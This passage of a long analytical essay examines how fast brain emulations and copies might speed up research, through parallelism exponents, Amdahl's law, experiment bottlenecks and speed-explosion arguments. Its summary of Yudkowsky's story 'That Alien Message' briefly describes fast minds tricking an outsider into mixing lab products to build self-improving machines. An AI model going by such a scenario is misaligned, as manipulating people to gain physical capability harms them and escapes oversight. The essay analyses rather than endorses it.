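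Other work benefits from speed because splitting it among many workers makes the result worse. Hanson imagines a very fast individual, or a small team, working for a subjective lifetime on a single software system. The design would be more coherent than one written by thousands of programmers. He also expects firms to finish large projects on time more often, by speeding up the workers on whichever part has fallen behind. The speed-up would be temporary, so a firm could pay a high price per hour without spending a lot in total.

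Sometimes a buyer would do better to wait. Sandberg mentions a 1999 result by Gottbrath and colleagues, who showed that a long calculation can finish sooner if it starts later, on a faster computer. Suppose a fixed budget buys an emulation running at five times real time now, and the speed it buys doubles every three years. A subjective century started today would take 20 years. If the buyer waited about six and a half years, the same budget would buy about 23 times real time, and the job would take a little over four years, finishing about eleven years from now.

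Unlike with the calculations in that example, an emulation's owner can save its state and move it to a new machine partway through. If the owner started today and upgraded continually within the same yearly budget, the emulation would finish the century in about seven and a half years, and waiting would save money but not time.

### Cheaper kinds of AI

Buyers who want fast thinking may prefer a language model to an emulation. The 20,000 H100s that one emulation needs could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading language model at once, at 8 to 16 chips each, or 200 copies of a model that needed 100 chips. At prices of \$10 to \$30 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), a 2,000-word memo costs less than ten cents. An emulated person might take several hours to write the memo, which would make it about a million times more expensive, though it could also be better.

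Emulation is at a disadvantage here because it reproduces how the brain works as well as what the brain achieves. In 2020, Joe Carlsmith surveyed estimates of the computing needed to match the brain's abilities and arrived at a central figure of $10^{15}$ operations per second. The five-compartment model needs several hundred times more, even with idle synapses skipped. Much of what the brain does, such as controlling breathing and balance, is also irrelevant to office work.

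One way to make emulations cheaper would be to train a smaller neural network to imitate one. The network might reproduce the next few seconds of someone's behaviour, but it is much less likely to capture how the person's beliefs and memories would develop over years. Collecting the training data could also mean running the full emulation for years of subjective time. If the imitation grew less like the original person, it would lose its main difference from other AI.

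Hanson avoids this competition by assuming, in *The Age of Em*, that other AI will be less than halfway to human-level abilities when emulations arrive, which leaves a long period of high demand for emulated workers. He based this on the field's rate of progress before 2016. The assumption looks much weaker in 2026, when language models already do some office work for cents and a convincing human emulation is at least twenty years away, even on Schons's optimistic forecast. AI would have to stall for decades for emulations to enter the labour market Hanson describes.

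The best reply is that some buyers want a particular person, or at least a human mind. A family might pay for a dead parent, and an institution might want the judgement of someone it has trusted for years. Researchers might want to examine a mind with human values to learn how those values work. Wealthy people might pay for their own emulation in order to go on living. A better or cheaper AI is no substitute in any of these cases, but the emulation has to be faithful, because a slightly inaccurate copy of a trusted adviser might not deserve the same trust.

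Most of these uses don't need much speed. A conversation with a family moves at the family's pace, and someone who wants to live longer doesn't gain any years by thinking faster. Other AI would compete for most of the work that benefits from high speed, such as trading, programming and research. One important exception is a crisis in which people want trusted humans to do years of thinking before a decision is due. Another is a world whose governments have agreed to stop developing more capable AI. In either case, a buyer might pay thousands of dollars an hour for a fast emulation because nothing cheaper would be acceptable.

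## What a group of fast copies adds

Someone who wants 100 person-years of emulated thinking within a year could run one mind at 100 times real time, or 100 copies in real time. The two plans need the same resources if a subjective hour needs the same resources at every speed. But the single mind could spend a subjective century following one line of thought, 100 times as long as any one copy could.

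### Deep work and broad work

Mastering a field requires learning things in sequence. If that takes a person ten years, a mind running a hundred times faster finishes in about five weeks, while a hundred copies running at normal speed are all still beginners after a year. A long proof also has to be worked out in sequence, because a mathematician often can't tell what to prove next until the previous step has worked.

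Checking 100,000 candidate molecules against published data is broad work, since any copy can take any molecule. A hundred copies would do this well, but they would finish no earlier than the fast mind, which checks molecules a hundred times faster than each copy.

Most projects are a mixture. Let $W$ be the total work in person-years, and let $D$ be the length of its critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps, in subjective years. With $n$ copies at a speed factor of $s$, the project takes at least

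$$T = \max\left(\frac{W}{n s},\ \frac{D}{s}\right)$$

calendar years. Suppose a project needs 1,000 person-years of work and has a critical path of 20 years. A hundred copies in real time could get through the volume in ten years, but the critical path keeps them busy for at least 20. One mind at 100 times real time needs ten years. A hundred copies at that speed could finish in about ten weeks. Beyond about 50 copies, the critical path is the tighter limit, and adding more copies brings the finish forward very little.

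Spigler (2018), in *The Temporal Singularity*, considers the same choice for simulated societies of artificial minds. Computing power that runs 100 agents in real time could instead run 10 at ten times the speed. Spigler thinks the best split between more agents, faster agents and cleverer agents may change as technology improves, so the owners might have to keep reallocating computing power. He also points out that adding agents may eventually stop helping because each takes too long to do its own part, and that running them all faster would fix this.

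### What each extra copy is worth

Even when a project has room for more workers, they get in each other's way. Two of them have the same idea, or one waits for another's results, or everyone spends the morning in meetings. The standard way to model this is to raise the number of workers to a power below 1:

$$Y = s\,n^{\lambda}$$

Here $Y$ is the group's output relative to that of one ordinary person working alone. If $\lambda$ is 1, members don't hinder one another, and output grows in proportion to the group's size. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a group needs four times as many members to double its output.

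A hundred copies at a speed factor of 100 have a nominal output of 10,000. The formula gives $100 \times 100^{0.5} = 1{,}000$ with an exponent of 0.5, and about 4,000 with an exponent of 0.8.

An organisation of 10,000 people has the same problem as the fast copies, but on a larger scale. At an exponent of 0.5, it produces only 100 times as much as one person. The copies produce ten times as much as the organisation, and matching them would take a million people. At 0.8, the copies produce two and a half times as much as the organisation, and matching them would take about 32,000 people.

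The formula gives very different results for groups that all live 10,000 person-years in a year:

| Speed factor | Copies | Output if $\lambda$ = 0.5 | Output if $\lambda$ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 630 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 1,600 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

For a fixed number of person-years, the formula always favours fewer and faster minds because it assumes that doubling speed doubles output. This overstates the benefit of speed wherever the work has to wait for experiments or for slower people. The formula also includes no penalty for the isolation of the single mind in the bottom row, which works alone for 10,000 years.

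Copies matter most once a single emulation can't run any faster. If the hardware allowed only five times real time, it would take 40,000 copies to match the output of a hundred copies running at 100 times real time, assuming output grows as the number of copies raised to the power 0.5. With an exponent of 0.8, it would take about 4,200.

### Where the exponents come from

The exponent comes from the economics of growth. Several models from around 1990 implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster, roughly in proportion. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicts this. In the model now named after him, knowledge $A$ grows at the rate

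$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

where $L$ is the number of researchers, $\delta$ is a constant, and $\phi$ describes how existing knowledge makes new discoveries easier or harder. Economists call the loss from a $\lambda$ below 1 the "stepping on toes" effect. Patent races are one cause, because rival firms run the same research in the hope of finishing first. A hundred copies with a single employer would have no reason to race each other, so an exponent measured across a whole economy may be too pessimistic for them.

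The size of this effect is hard to judge because the published estimates vary so much. Sequeira and Neves (2020) pooled them in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*.

Forecasters of automated AI research also need an exponent. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) considers a company that replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, all thinking 30 times faster than a person, for 900 times as much thinking. Forethought applies an exponent of 0.6 to the number of researchers and none to their speed, which reduces the 900 to about 230. The company has no more computing power for experiments than before, so Forethought takes the square root, which leaves a 15-fold speed-up in software progress. The 30 copies contribute a factor of 2.8 and the 30-fold speed a factor of 5.5. For a hundred copies at 100 times human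 speed, the same method gives about 1,600, or 40 after taking the square root.

These results look more precise than they are. Forethought says in a footnote that it knows of no good evidence for the 0.6 value. Five researchers from leading AI companies considered the same scenario in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), and their guesses at the overall speed-up in AI progress ranged from 2-fold to 20-fold.

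The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will automate its own development, uses an exponent of about 0.5 for programmers working in parallel. It says that only some of its values rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. So the range from 0.5 to 0.8 is reasonable to try, but no one has measured the exponent for brain emulations.

Even without duplicated effort, a group gains less when only part of its work speeds up. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, works through a case in which AI lets researchers produce eight times as much code but doesn't help with the rest of their job. If coding takes half their time, a common economic formula puts the gain in research output at $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8-fold. Copies of a single programmer would have this problem in an extreme form, because they would multiply only the programming. But some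 of them could fix it by learning the other half of the job. At a speed factor of 100, five subjective years of study would take under three weeks.

A more basic objection is that a power law may be the wrong curve. Under a power law, more researchers always help, so a large enough group could make progress at any speed. Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because somebody has to think of each improvement, install it and test it, usually over several rounds.

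Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, proposes instead that a project can use only as many researchers at a time as its tools for dividing and recombining work allow, and that any beyond this limit add nothing. If a project could use only 20 copies, a group of a hundred running at a speed factor of 100 would produce no more than 2,000 times as much as one person, even if those 20 never got in each other's way. Better tools would raise the limit, but someone has to invent them first. In the factory, for example, accurate simulators would help because engineers could test many changes at once.

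Experiments with groups of AI agents could provide some evidence on how much extra copies add. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, for a fixed period and seeing when the extra agents start to duplicate each other's work. He says the question "has barely been studied". The results would be only a rough guide to emulations, because language models can take in a colleague's entire log in seconds, while emulated people would have to read it.

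### Train one, copy a hundred

The power law also leaves out the main advantage of copying, which is that only one mind has to learn the job. If a job takes ten years to learn, a hundred people need 1,000 person-years of training. One emulation could train for ten years, and its owner could then make a hundred copies of it.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests that an owner could teach thousands or millions of copies of one emulation by different methods, test them all, keep the best as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. The owner could test changes to the emulation software in the same way, including ones that mimic drugs or brain surgery. Shulman expects most of these changes to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, with an occasional success. *The Impact of Running People on Computers* adds that the treatment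 and control groups in such trials could be copies of the same person, which would remove much of the noise that makes experiments on people expensive.

Shulman also proposes temporary copies, each starting from a moment when the emulation was working at its best. The owner would delete each copy after one short task and start the next task with a fresh one, so no computing power would be used for sleep or for slower work late in the day. Shulman thinks this might increase productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. For longer jobs, the emulation would first learn the background, and copies saved at that point would each do part of the work.

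Hanson expects something similar in *The Age of Em*. He calls all the copies of one person a "clan", and a copy that exists for a single short task a "spur".

Temporary copies could explore both sides of an uncertain claim in a way that has no real equivalent among ordinary workers. A person who isn't sure whether a claim is true finds it hard to reason wholeheartedly from either answer. *The Impact of Running People on Computers* suggests restarting an emulation several times from the same saved state, firmly assuring some copies that the claim is true and others that it is false, and seeing where each line of thought leads.

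Running many copies lets them do more work at once. A thousand copies that each run for an hour do a thousand hours of work, but none of them can follow a thought that takes longer than an hour. They can pass on only what fits in the notes they leave behind.

### Would the copies agree to it?

Shulman's methods depend on emulations that accept deletion. He uses the term "superorganism" for a group of copies whose members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims, and argues that such groups would out-compete workers who cared mainly about their own survival.

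Shulman cites a survey of philosophers as evidence that suitable people exist. The survey described a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought the traveller dies. Shulman concedes that the survey covers only the case where a person continues as a copy. A temporary worker has to accept that it will end, while a sibling copied from the same earlier state carries on without any memory of the worker's last hour. Some people might see that as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept it the way a soldier accepts the risk of dying for a country.

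He also expects a superorganism to have an advantage in trust. Copies of one saved state start out with the same loyalties, so an employer could examine that state thoroughly, with psychological tests and staged temptations, and rely on the results for every new copy. Deleting each copy soon after it is made would leave its values little time to change.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that shared values matter less than Shulman thinks. Identical values don't guarantee good coordination, and property, contracts and trade let people with different values coordinate quite well. Emulations could agree to the terms of a copy's life, including how it ends, before the copy exists. Hanson also expects a group that keeps resetting its members to one central mind to innovate much less, because it discards what they learn on the job.

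Shulman and Hanson disagree mostly about scale. Shulman thinks superorganisms might grow large enough to govern a civilisation, and Hanson sees no reason to expect that. But he accepts that all the workers in some range of jobs may be copies of one intensively trained emulation and would coordinate a little better as a result, a description that fits a group of a hundred.

### The same blind spots

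Similar minds make similar mistakes. If a hundred copies of a mathematician check a proof, and the original tends to overlook a certain kind of gap, the hundredth check will probably add very little.

Statisticians have a simple formula for this. Suppose $n$ advisers each make an estimate, and the correlation between any two advisers' errors is $\rho$. The average of their estimates is then only as accurate as the average of

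$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

fully independent advisers. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred advisers are worth about nine independent ones. With 0.5 they are worth two, and with 0.9 barely more than one. However many advisers there are, the number never exceeds $1/\rho$.

Nobody knows the correlation for copies of one person. It would presumably be very high just after copying and fall as the copies had different experiences. Trammell describes the biases of today's AI systems as highly correlated across running copies, and calls this a severe limitation. He writes that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr did.

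He expects AI developers to solve the problem eventually, because they can retrain artificial networks to think differently from one another. Emulations leave less room for this because they are meant to stay faithful to a particular brain.

The obvious remedy for shared errors is to scan more people. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.5 between copies of the same person and 0.1 between different people. Averaging the judgments of a hundred copies of one person would then reduce error about as much as averaging those of two independent advisers. Ten copies each of ten people would be equivalent to almost seven independent advisers, and a hundred different people to nine. Ten originals would therefore provide most of the benefit of a hundred, with a tenth of the training. The numbers are invented, but it seems likely that a team copied from a few different people would do much better than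 one copied from a single person at choosing research directions or catching errors.

Correlated mistakes among the copies matter less when the work splits into separate pieces. A hundred copies can still translate a hundred different books, although they may all mistranslate the same idiom.

### Copies that grow apart

Experience would make the copies more varied, but it would also leave them with less background in common, and at high speed this would happen quickly. A hundred copies of a forty-year-old, running at 100 times real time, would each live more than forty years in five calendar months, which is longer than the original had lived before the copying. By the end of the year, each would be 140, and they would share less than a third of their memories. An employer who tested the original's loyalty in January would know much less about the copies by December.

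Hanson warns that once copies have adapted to different tasks, there may be no easy way to combine them into one mind with all their skills. Learning would have changed many of the same synapses in different ways in any two copies, and averaging those changes would be more likely to damage both copies' memories than to preserve them. A single copy trained on a bit of everything would avoid this problem, but Hanson expects it to be much worse at each task than a specialist.

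So the copies would have to tell each other what they had learned, as people do. If each wrote one book a year, and a book took ten hours to read, keeping up with the other 99 would take 990 hours, about half an ordinary working year. They could read summaries instead, or appoint some copies to do the reading, but then most of them would know only a little of what the group knew.

An employer could also replace the whole group every month with new copies of one member, which would restore the shared background and much of the trust. But each copy lives through more than eight years in that month, so every restart would discard over 800 person-years of experience from the other 99, except for what they had written down.

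## Work that fast thinking cannot hurry

A hundred fast copies could plan an experiment in minutes, but if the experiment requires growing cells in a dish, the cells will still grow at their usual rate. Step 5 of the speed-up argument assumes that copies do useful work in proportion to their speed. The more of a project's time is spent waiting for something outside the computer, the less this assumption holds.

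Amdahl's law, which limits the speed of a brain simulation, also applies to projects. Let $p$ be the share of a project's original length that goes on thinking, and $s$ the speed factor. The thinking shrinks by a factor of $s$ and the rest stays as long as it was:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

| Share that is thinking | Speed-up at $s$ = 10 | Speed-up at $s$ = 100 | Limit at any speed |
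|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If a project is 99 per cent thinking and 1 per cent waiting, speeding up the thinking a hundredfold makes the whole project only about 50 times faster. To become 90 times faster, a year-long project could include only about ten hours of waiting.

If a 12-month project consists of nine months of thinking and three of waiting, a speed factor of 100 cuts the thinking to less than three days and the whole project to about 3.1 months. Raising the factor from 100 to 1,000 would save another two and a half days.

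For the emulation, the three months of waiting last 25 subjective years, and the work takes nine subjective months. If it ran at full speed throughout, it would have nothing to do on that project 97 per cent of the time. Its owner could pause it or give it other projects during the waits. With enough laboratories, it could keep about 34 such projects going at once and complete a hundred times as many per year as a person who also filled the waits with other work. Each project would still take about three months. That hardly matters if the projects are independent, but when each one builds on the last, the waits add up.

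### A year in a day

The chamber in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* is a room from the cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*. Its door opens once a day, after a full year has passed inside, so time runs 365 times faster in the room. The essay argues that such a room would have surprisingly few uses in the real world.

The sealed door is the main problem for research. Someone who needs to replace a failed hard drive or get one more chemical has to wait until the year is over. They also lose touch with colleagues who might have told them in the first week that their idea was wrong, or that another field had already solved the problem. Taking a group along helps a little, but its members can talk each other into the same mistake.

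The people inside also age. A student could come out after a few weeks with a dozen doctorates, but would have spent their best years in something like a prison cell. They could have studied for the same number of years outside, in more comfort.

The room would mostly help people who are competing to finish first. A software company might pay millions to have its best programmers clear a year's backlog overnight, and a hedge fund might do the same with its analysts. The room could also age things. Wine would mature by a year each day, and engineers could test a clock designed to run for 10,000 years in about 27 years. Speeding up an emulation can't do this, because it affects only the emulation and its virtual surroundings, while the room speeds up everything inside it.

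An emulation is much better off in other respects. It can send an email and order supplies, although a web page that loads in one second would take 100 subjective seconds. While it waits, it can switch to another task or, if nothing else is worth doing, slow down to real time. It has no body to age, so it could spend the subjective years needed for a dozen doctorates without growing old. The essay suggests that people who doubt the value of speed are picturing a mind locked in the chamber.

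That is a fair reply to the claim that a fast mind would be cut off from the world, but it doesn't remove the limit in Amdahl's law. In the essay's example, Google's programmers produce a year's worth of code in a day. Other people still have to review it, test it under real conditions and get it to customers.

### Which fields have to wait

According to the same essay, "the more concrete a field, the less the benefit". Spigler likewise expects theoretical work in mathematics, computer science and philosophy to gain the most from speed, because it may rarely need outside data. Benjamin Jones, a different economist from the Jones of the growth model, makes a similar distinction for AI in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025). He thinks very capable machines could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, but perhaps only modestly in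 drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large share of the work.

A mathematician needs little more than books, colleagues and time. If other fast minds can check the proofs, $p$ may be close to 1, and emulations could conceivably do a hundred years of mathematics in a year. But few mathematical problems are urgent, so there may be less reason to pay for faster work in mathematics than in any other field, even though mathematics would speed up the most.

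Writing software is nearly all thinking too, but finding out whether it works takes time. An hour-long test run would feel like four days to the programmer, unless the test also ran on faster computers. Sandberg points out that the time needed to find a bug is proportional to the average time between failures. If a fault appears once in every thousand hours of use, one tester will need about six weeks to find it, and a thousand testers about an hour. But if the fault appears only after the program has run for a year in a working hospital, extra testers won't find it any sooner. Sandberg notes that when software is tied to people or machinery, the outside world becomes the bottleneck.

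Even research at a desk involves some waiting. Jones describes a typical economics project that uses American government records. The researchers must propose it to the Census Bureau, wait for approval, work at a secure data centre, and go through a disclosure process at the end. An emulated economist could finish the analysis in an afternoon but then wait subjective years for permission to publish it.

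Faster thinking cannot shorten the time it takes to see how a drug affects patients. A trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, six of them in trials. If the other four years of work went a hundred times faster, development would still take just over six years, a speed-up of about 1.7 times.

Anyone developing a new material has to make samples and then wear them out. Engineers can shorten some tests with heat or heavy loads, but this assumes that ten weeks in an oven does the same damage as ten years outdoors, which they can check only by waiting. Large machines also respond slowly. In Sandberg's analysis, the delay between a command and its result grows roughly in proportion to the machine's size, so chemistry on a tiny chip can keep up with a fast mind better than a blast furnace can. Work that needs a new factory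 or particle accelerator, including chip making, also has to wait for it to be built.

Computers have already made some of the thinking in research vastly faster, which is a partial test of the speed-up argument. Jones says that inverting a single large matrix for a statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand, but his computer does it in a minute. Economics hasn't sped up by anything like as much. He sees the same pattern with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It radically improved one important step in drug design, but on its own it hasn't made the whole process much faster.

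This history is weaker evidence against emulation than it looks, because computers sped up only a few narrow tasks and left people to do the rest of the thinking at their usual pace. An emulation would speed up all of the thinking at once, including the choice of what to calculate. In Jones's model, if infinitely productive machines did a quarter of the research tasks that people now do, progress would be at most 4 times faster. If they did 90 per cent, it could be up to 225 times faster. Both figures depend on the assumptions that machines already account for a third of research spending and that slow tasks hold back fast ones about as strongly as in Amdahl's law. Jones supports the second assumption with estimates from hundreds of fields, but those estimates come from differences between the people in research teams, and nobody has measured what happens when the same people think a hundred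 times faster.

### Shortening the wait

On his blog, The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". His examples are cancer, ageing and nuclear fusion. He argues that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions by reading all the existing research and thinking about it.

Kelly is right that some facts aren't in the literature. But Amdahl's law treats the waiting time as fixed, and better thinking could reduce it. In the 12-month example, halving the three months of waiting would shorten the project from 3.1 months to 1.6, a far bigger gain than another tenfold increase in speed would bring.

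Emulations could avoid some slow experiments by running simulations instead. Engineers already test many designs in software before they build anything. This works when they know the rules that govern the system and a computer can apply them quickly enough. It fails when they are trying to discover one of those rules. Brain emulation itself faces this limit, because neuroscientists cannot use a simulation to learn how synapses store lasting memories until someone has measured how real synapses change.

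Laboratories can also save time by running many experiments at once. If a laboratory has 1,000 compounds to test and each test takes a month, testing them one at a time takes 83 years. Testing 100 at a time takes ten months, and testing all of them together takes one month. Beyond that, more equipment doesn't help. If a search needs ten rounds of these tests, and each round depends on the results of the last, it will take at least ten months no matter how many laboratories take part.

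Money that a project saves on thinking could pay for the extra equipment. Suppose a project spends half its budget on thinking and the rest on experiments, and thinking becomes free. If the experiments stay the same, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 2. If the project spends the savings on experiments, it can run them twice as fast, and Jones's model gives a speed-up of 4. Extra money helps when experiments are slow because they lack equipment or staff, but doubling the budget of a five-year survival trial doesn't make it finish in two and a half years. The savings also depend on thinking becoming cheaper, but a faster emulation costs about the same per subjective hour as a slower one.

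More thought could also help researchers choose better experiments. They often run a test because it is easier than predicting the result, or because they haven't noticed the answer in an old paper. An emulated scientist with 25 subjective years between experiments would have time to analyse the last result thoroughly and design the next test to settle several questions at once.

Nobody knows how much this would help, but *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, offers a way to think about it for AI research, where the experiments are computations. It compares three AI companies with the same computing power. An ordinary one has 4,000 employees and a year to work. A second has only 800 employees, none of them above average, and a week to work. Most people would expect it to achieve far less. A third has 200,000 employees, all as good as the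 best in the field, who get 50 years' worth of working time in the year. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that if slowing researchers down by a factor of 50 would be so damaging, speeding them up by the same factor should help a great deal, even without more computing power for experiments. Their best guess is that the third company would make progress about 20 times faster than the ordinary one.

The argument is a useful check on the intuition that experiments limit everything. If they did, the company with one week should do nearly as well as the company with a year. But Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge that slowing research down may hurt more than speeding it up helps. People need time to get started on a task, so they get less than a fiftieth of a year's work done in a week. Similarly, a farm with a hundredth of its usual water would lose most of its wheat, but a hundred times the usual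 water wouldn't produce a hundred times the harvest. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that research is like this, because the computing power available to AI researchers has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and the increase has remained useful.

The guess of 20 also depends on experiments being easy to divide up. AI researchers can run a thousand small experiments on a thousand chips and learn something about large experiments from small ones. Medical researchers can test a drug on mice instead of people, but those tests are a much less reliable guide to how the drug will work in people.

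### How much the existing data can tell

Fast minds could also try to learn more from existing data. Jones cites the idea that each researcher knows a shrinking share of what humanity knows, because there is more to learn every year. An emulation with subjective decades to read could connect results from fields that no single person has time to master. How much it would find is hard to predict.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) argues that people use only a tiny part of the information in what they observe. In the story, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that encodes a picture, one bit per second. The picture takes about a month and a half to arrive, and the next one doesn't start for ten years. The average IQ in this world is 140 on our scale, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. People work out that the pictures show objects in a space with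 five dimensions, and after a few more pictures they know much of the physics of that space. The senders live outside the simulated universe that contains the Earth, and they think so much more slowly than its inhabitants that the ten years between pictures are an instant to them.

Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a possible explanation by the third frame, though it might still favour Newton's theory. The blogger titotal wrote a critique of this passage. By a rough calculation, an apple filmed at 30 frames per second falls about two centimetres between the first frame and the third. In the Earth's gravity, the two theories' predictions differ by something like one part in a billion, which over two centimetres is less than the width of an atom. No webcam could detect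 that, so a mind that had thought of both theories couldn't determine from the video which was right.

In the story itself, for example, the whole civilisation thinks for ten years after the first picture and ends up with two leading theories. It cannot decide between them until the second picture starts to arrive, at one bit per second. The first 128 bits, which take about two minutes, rule out one of the theories. The third picture forces another major revision.

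Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what data can show. One additional bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. Picking out one of $N$ equally likely explanations therefore takes at least

$$\log_2 N$$

bits on average, which is about 20 for a million explanations. He also accepts that a bit says nothing about a quantity with which it has no correlation. His point is that people are nowhere near the limit. That may well be true of the human genome, or of a telescope's archives, which contain billions of bits that nobody has fully analysed. It is less help with a new drug, because if nobody has ever taken it, existing medical records contain only indirect evidence about its side effects.

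The story also involves speeds far beyond anything in the speed-up argument. Half a billion years pass on Earth during three of the senders' days, a speed factor of about 60 billion. At a factor of 100, an emulation watching an ordinary video would have about three seconds to think about each frame. It would need five weeks to give one picture ten years of thought. The story also has a planet full of geniuses working on the problem, far more than the small research group of a hundred copies in the speed-up argument.

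Even with these advantages, the people in the story end up waiting for laboratories. Once they have access to the senders' internet, they spend about a century of their own time, or a twentieth of a second in the senders' world, on the equivalent of protein folding. Then they have to send orders to laboratories there, wait for the products to arrive by post, and trick someone into mixing them. The result is a tiny machine that builds better machines, and only after three generations of these can they "begin to do things at a reasonable speed". This last stage presumably takes up much of the three days. So the story supports the view that fast thinkers could need far fewer experiments than people do, but it doesn't show that they could manage with none.

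### Speeding up the laboratory as well

One way around slow laboratories is to simulate the laboratory too. Spigler proposes running an entire society of artificial minds in a simulated world that is sped up along with them. They could use simulated equipment and would notice no delay unless they needed something from outside. If they also improved the computers that ran them, thousands or millions of years of their history might pass in a short time for us. Spigler calls the start of this process the "Temporal Singularity".

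The members of such a society could do mathematics, write software, and design machines whose physics engineers already understand. They could also try out forms of government over simulated centuries, which Spigler counts among the main attractions. We could learn about people from the results only to the extent that the members behaved like people.

Emulations living in a simulated world couldn't discover a fact about nature that nobody had built into it. If the programmers didn't know how a certain protein causes dementia, the simulated protein would do whatever their guess implied, and a thousand years of careful experiments would only reveal that guess. The emulations might even become very confident in it, because every laboratory would get the same answer.

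Simulating a laboratory from the basic laws of physics alone would avoid some of this, but it takes too much computing. Programs that follow every atom in a molecule usually advance in steps of about a femtosecond, a millionth of a nanosecond, so one second of chemistry takes about $10^{15}$ steps, one after another. At a speed factor of 100, the computer would have to complete $10^{17}$ steps per second, a hundred times the rate at which a computer made of ordinary matter would start to break up. Simulated laboratories would therefore have to rely on shortcuts that someone would have to check against real experiments.

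Spigler doesn't think a perfect copy of the physical world is necessary. The society could alternate between fast work inside the simulation and experiments outside it, and feed the results back in before the next round. Suppose a round takes people 13 months, with a year of thinking and a month of experiments. At a speed factor of 100, the society would finish it in just over a month, so it would advance about 12 times as fast. It could shorten the experiments by using some of its thinking time to write efficient instructions for large numbers of workers outside. But Spigler accepts that it would always depend on the outside world for data, maintenance and the manufacture of whatever it invented, and that this might ultimately limit how fast it could usefully run.

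## Whether fast minds could speed up their own hardware

A society of fast minds would need new computers from outside but could design them itself. If its members moved onto each new generation as soon as it was ready, they would think faster and could design the next one sooner. The philosopher Chalmers (2010) calls this loop the "speed explosion" in *The Singularity*, his analysis of runaway progress in machine intelligence.

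Chalmers quotes a short version from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky. Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work. Once minds at human speed do that work on computers, the first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on:

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

After seven doublings, an emulation runs at 128 times human speed, and only 11 days of the four years remain. The infinitely many remaining doublings would have to fit into those 11 days, which is physically impossible. Chalmers accepts this, but he thinks it unlikely that human thought is anywhere near the physical limits. Even if the doublings stopped early, they could still take minds far beyond human speed.

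The sum is always twice the length of the first doubling. The limit therefore comes after six years if an emulation's speed depends on memory bandwidth, which takes about three years to double, and after forty years if it depends on clock speeds, which take about twenty.

The loop also needs emulations that already run at a reasonable speed. At a speed factor of 0.1, two subjective years of work take 20 calendar years, and human engineers would have produced many better chips by then. There must also be enough emulations, because a whole industry produced the two-year doubling, and a hundred copies running in real time could not replace it.

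### Harder problems and better tools

The series assumes that each doubling takes as much work as the last, but chip research has become harder. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Over about twenty doublings, that means each took about 15 per cent more work than the one before.

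If every doubling takes $q$ times as much work as the one before, the total becomes

$$2 + 2\left(\frac{q}{2}\right) + 2\left(\frac{q}{2}\right)^2 + \dots = \frac{4}{2-q} \text{ years}$$

as long as $q$ is less than 2. With $q$ at 1.15, the limit moves from four years to 4.7. So the historical decline in returns would barely delay a speed explosion, provided that the rest of Yudkowsky's assumptions held.

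Yudkowsky gave up the argument. Chalmers notes that the 1996 essay is now labeled "obsolete" and that Yudkowsky's later work doesn't rely on hardware trends. In a later essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagines giving engineers at the chipmaker Intel sealed computers from the future, and doubts that chips would then improve ten times as fast. The example is better evidence about faster tools than about faster engineers, because the engineers in it still think at human speed.

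### Faster is not cleverer

Chalmers separates the speed explosion from the "intelligence explosion" that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965, in which each machine designs a more intelligent one. Either could happen without the other. Chalmers also combines them in an example where each generation is twice as fast as the last and 10 per cent more intelligent. After ten generations, the machines would be 1,024 times as fast but only 2.6 times as intelligent, if intelligence can be measured on such a scale.

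An emulation that stays faithful to one person's brain can take part only in the speed explosion, because it would become faster but not cleverer. It might still design the chips for a cleverer kind of machine.

### Solomonoff's growing workforce

The older version of the loop works through numbers instead of speed. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined machines as capable as computer scientists, whose owners keep buying more of them. He wrote $c$ for the size of the research community, people and machines together, with $c = 1$ at the start. The computing power that a dollar buys is $x$, also 1 at the start, and $R$ is the yearly spending on new machines. Then

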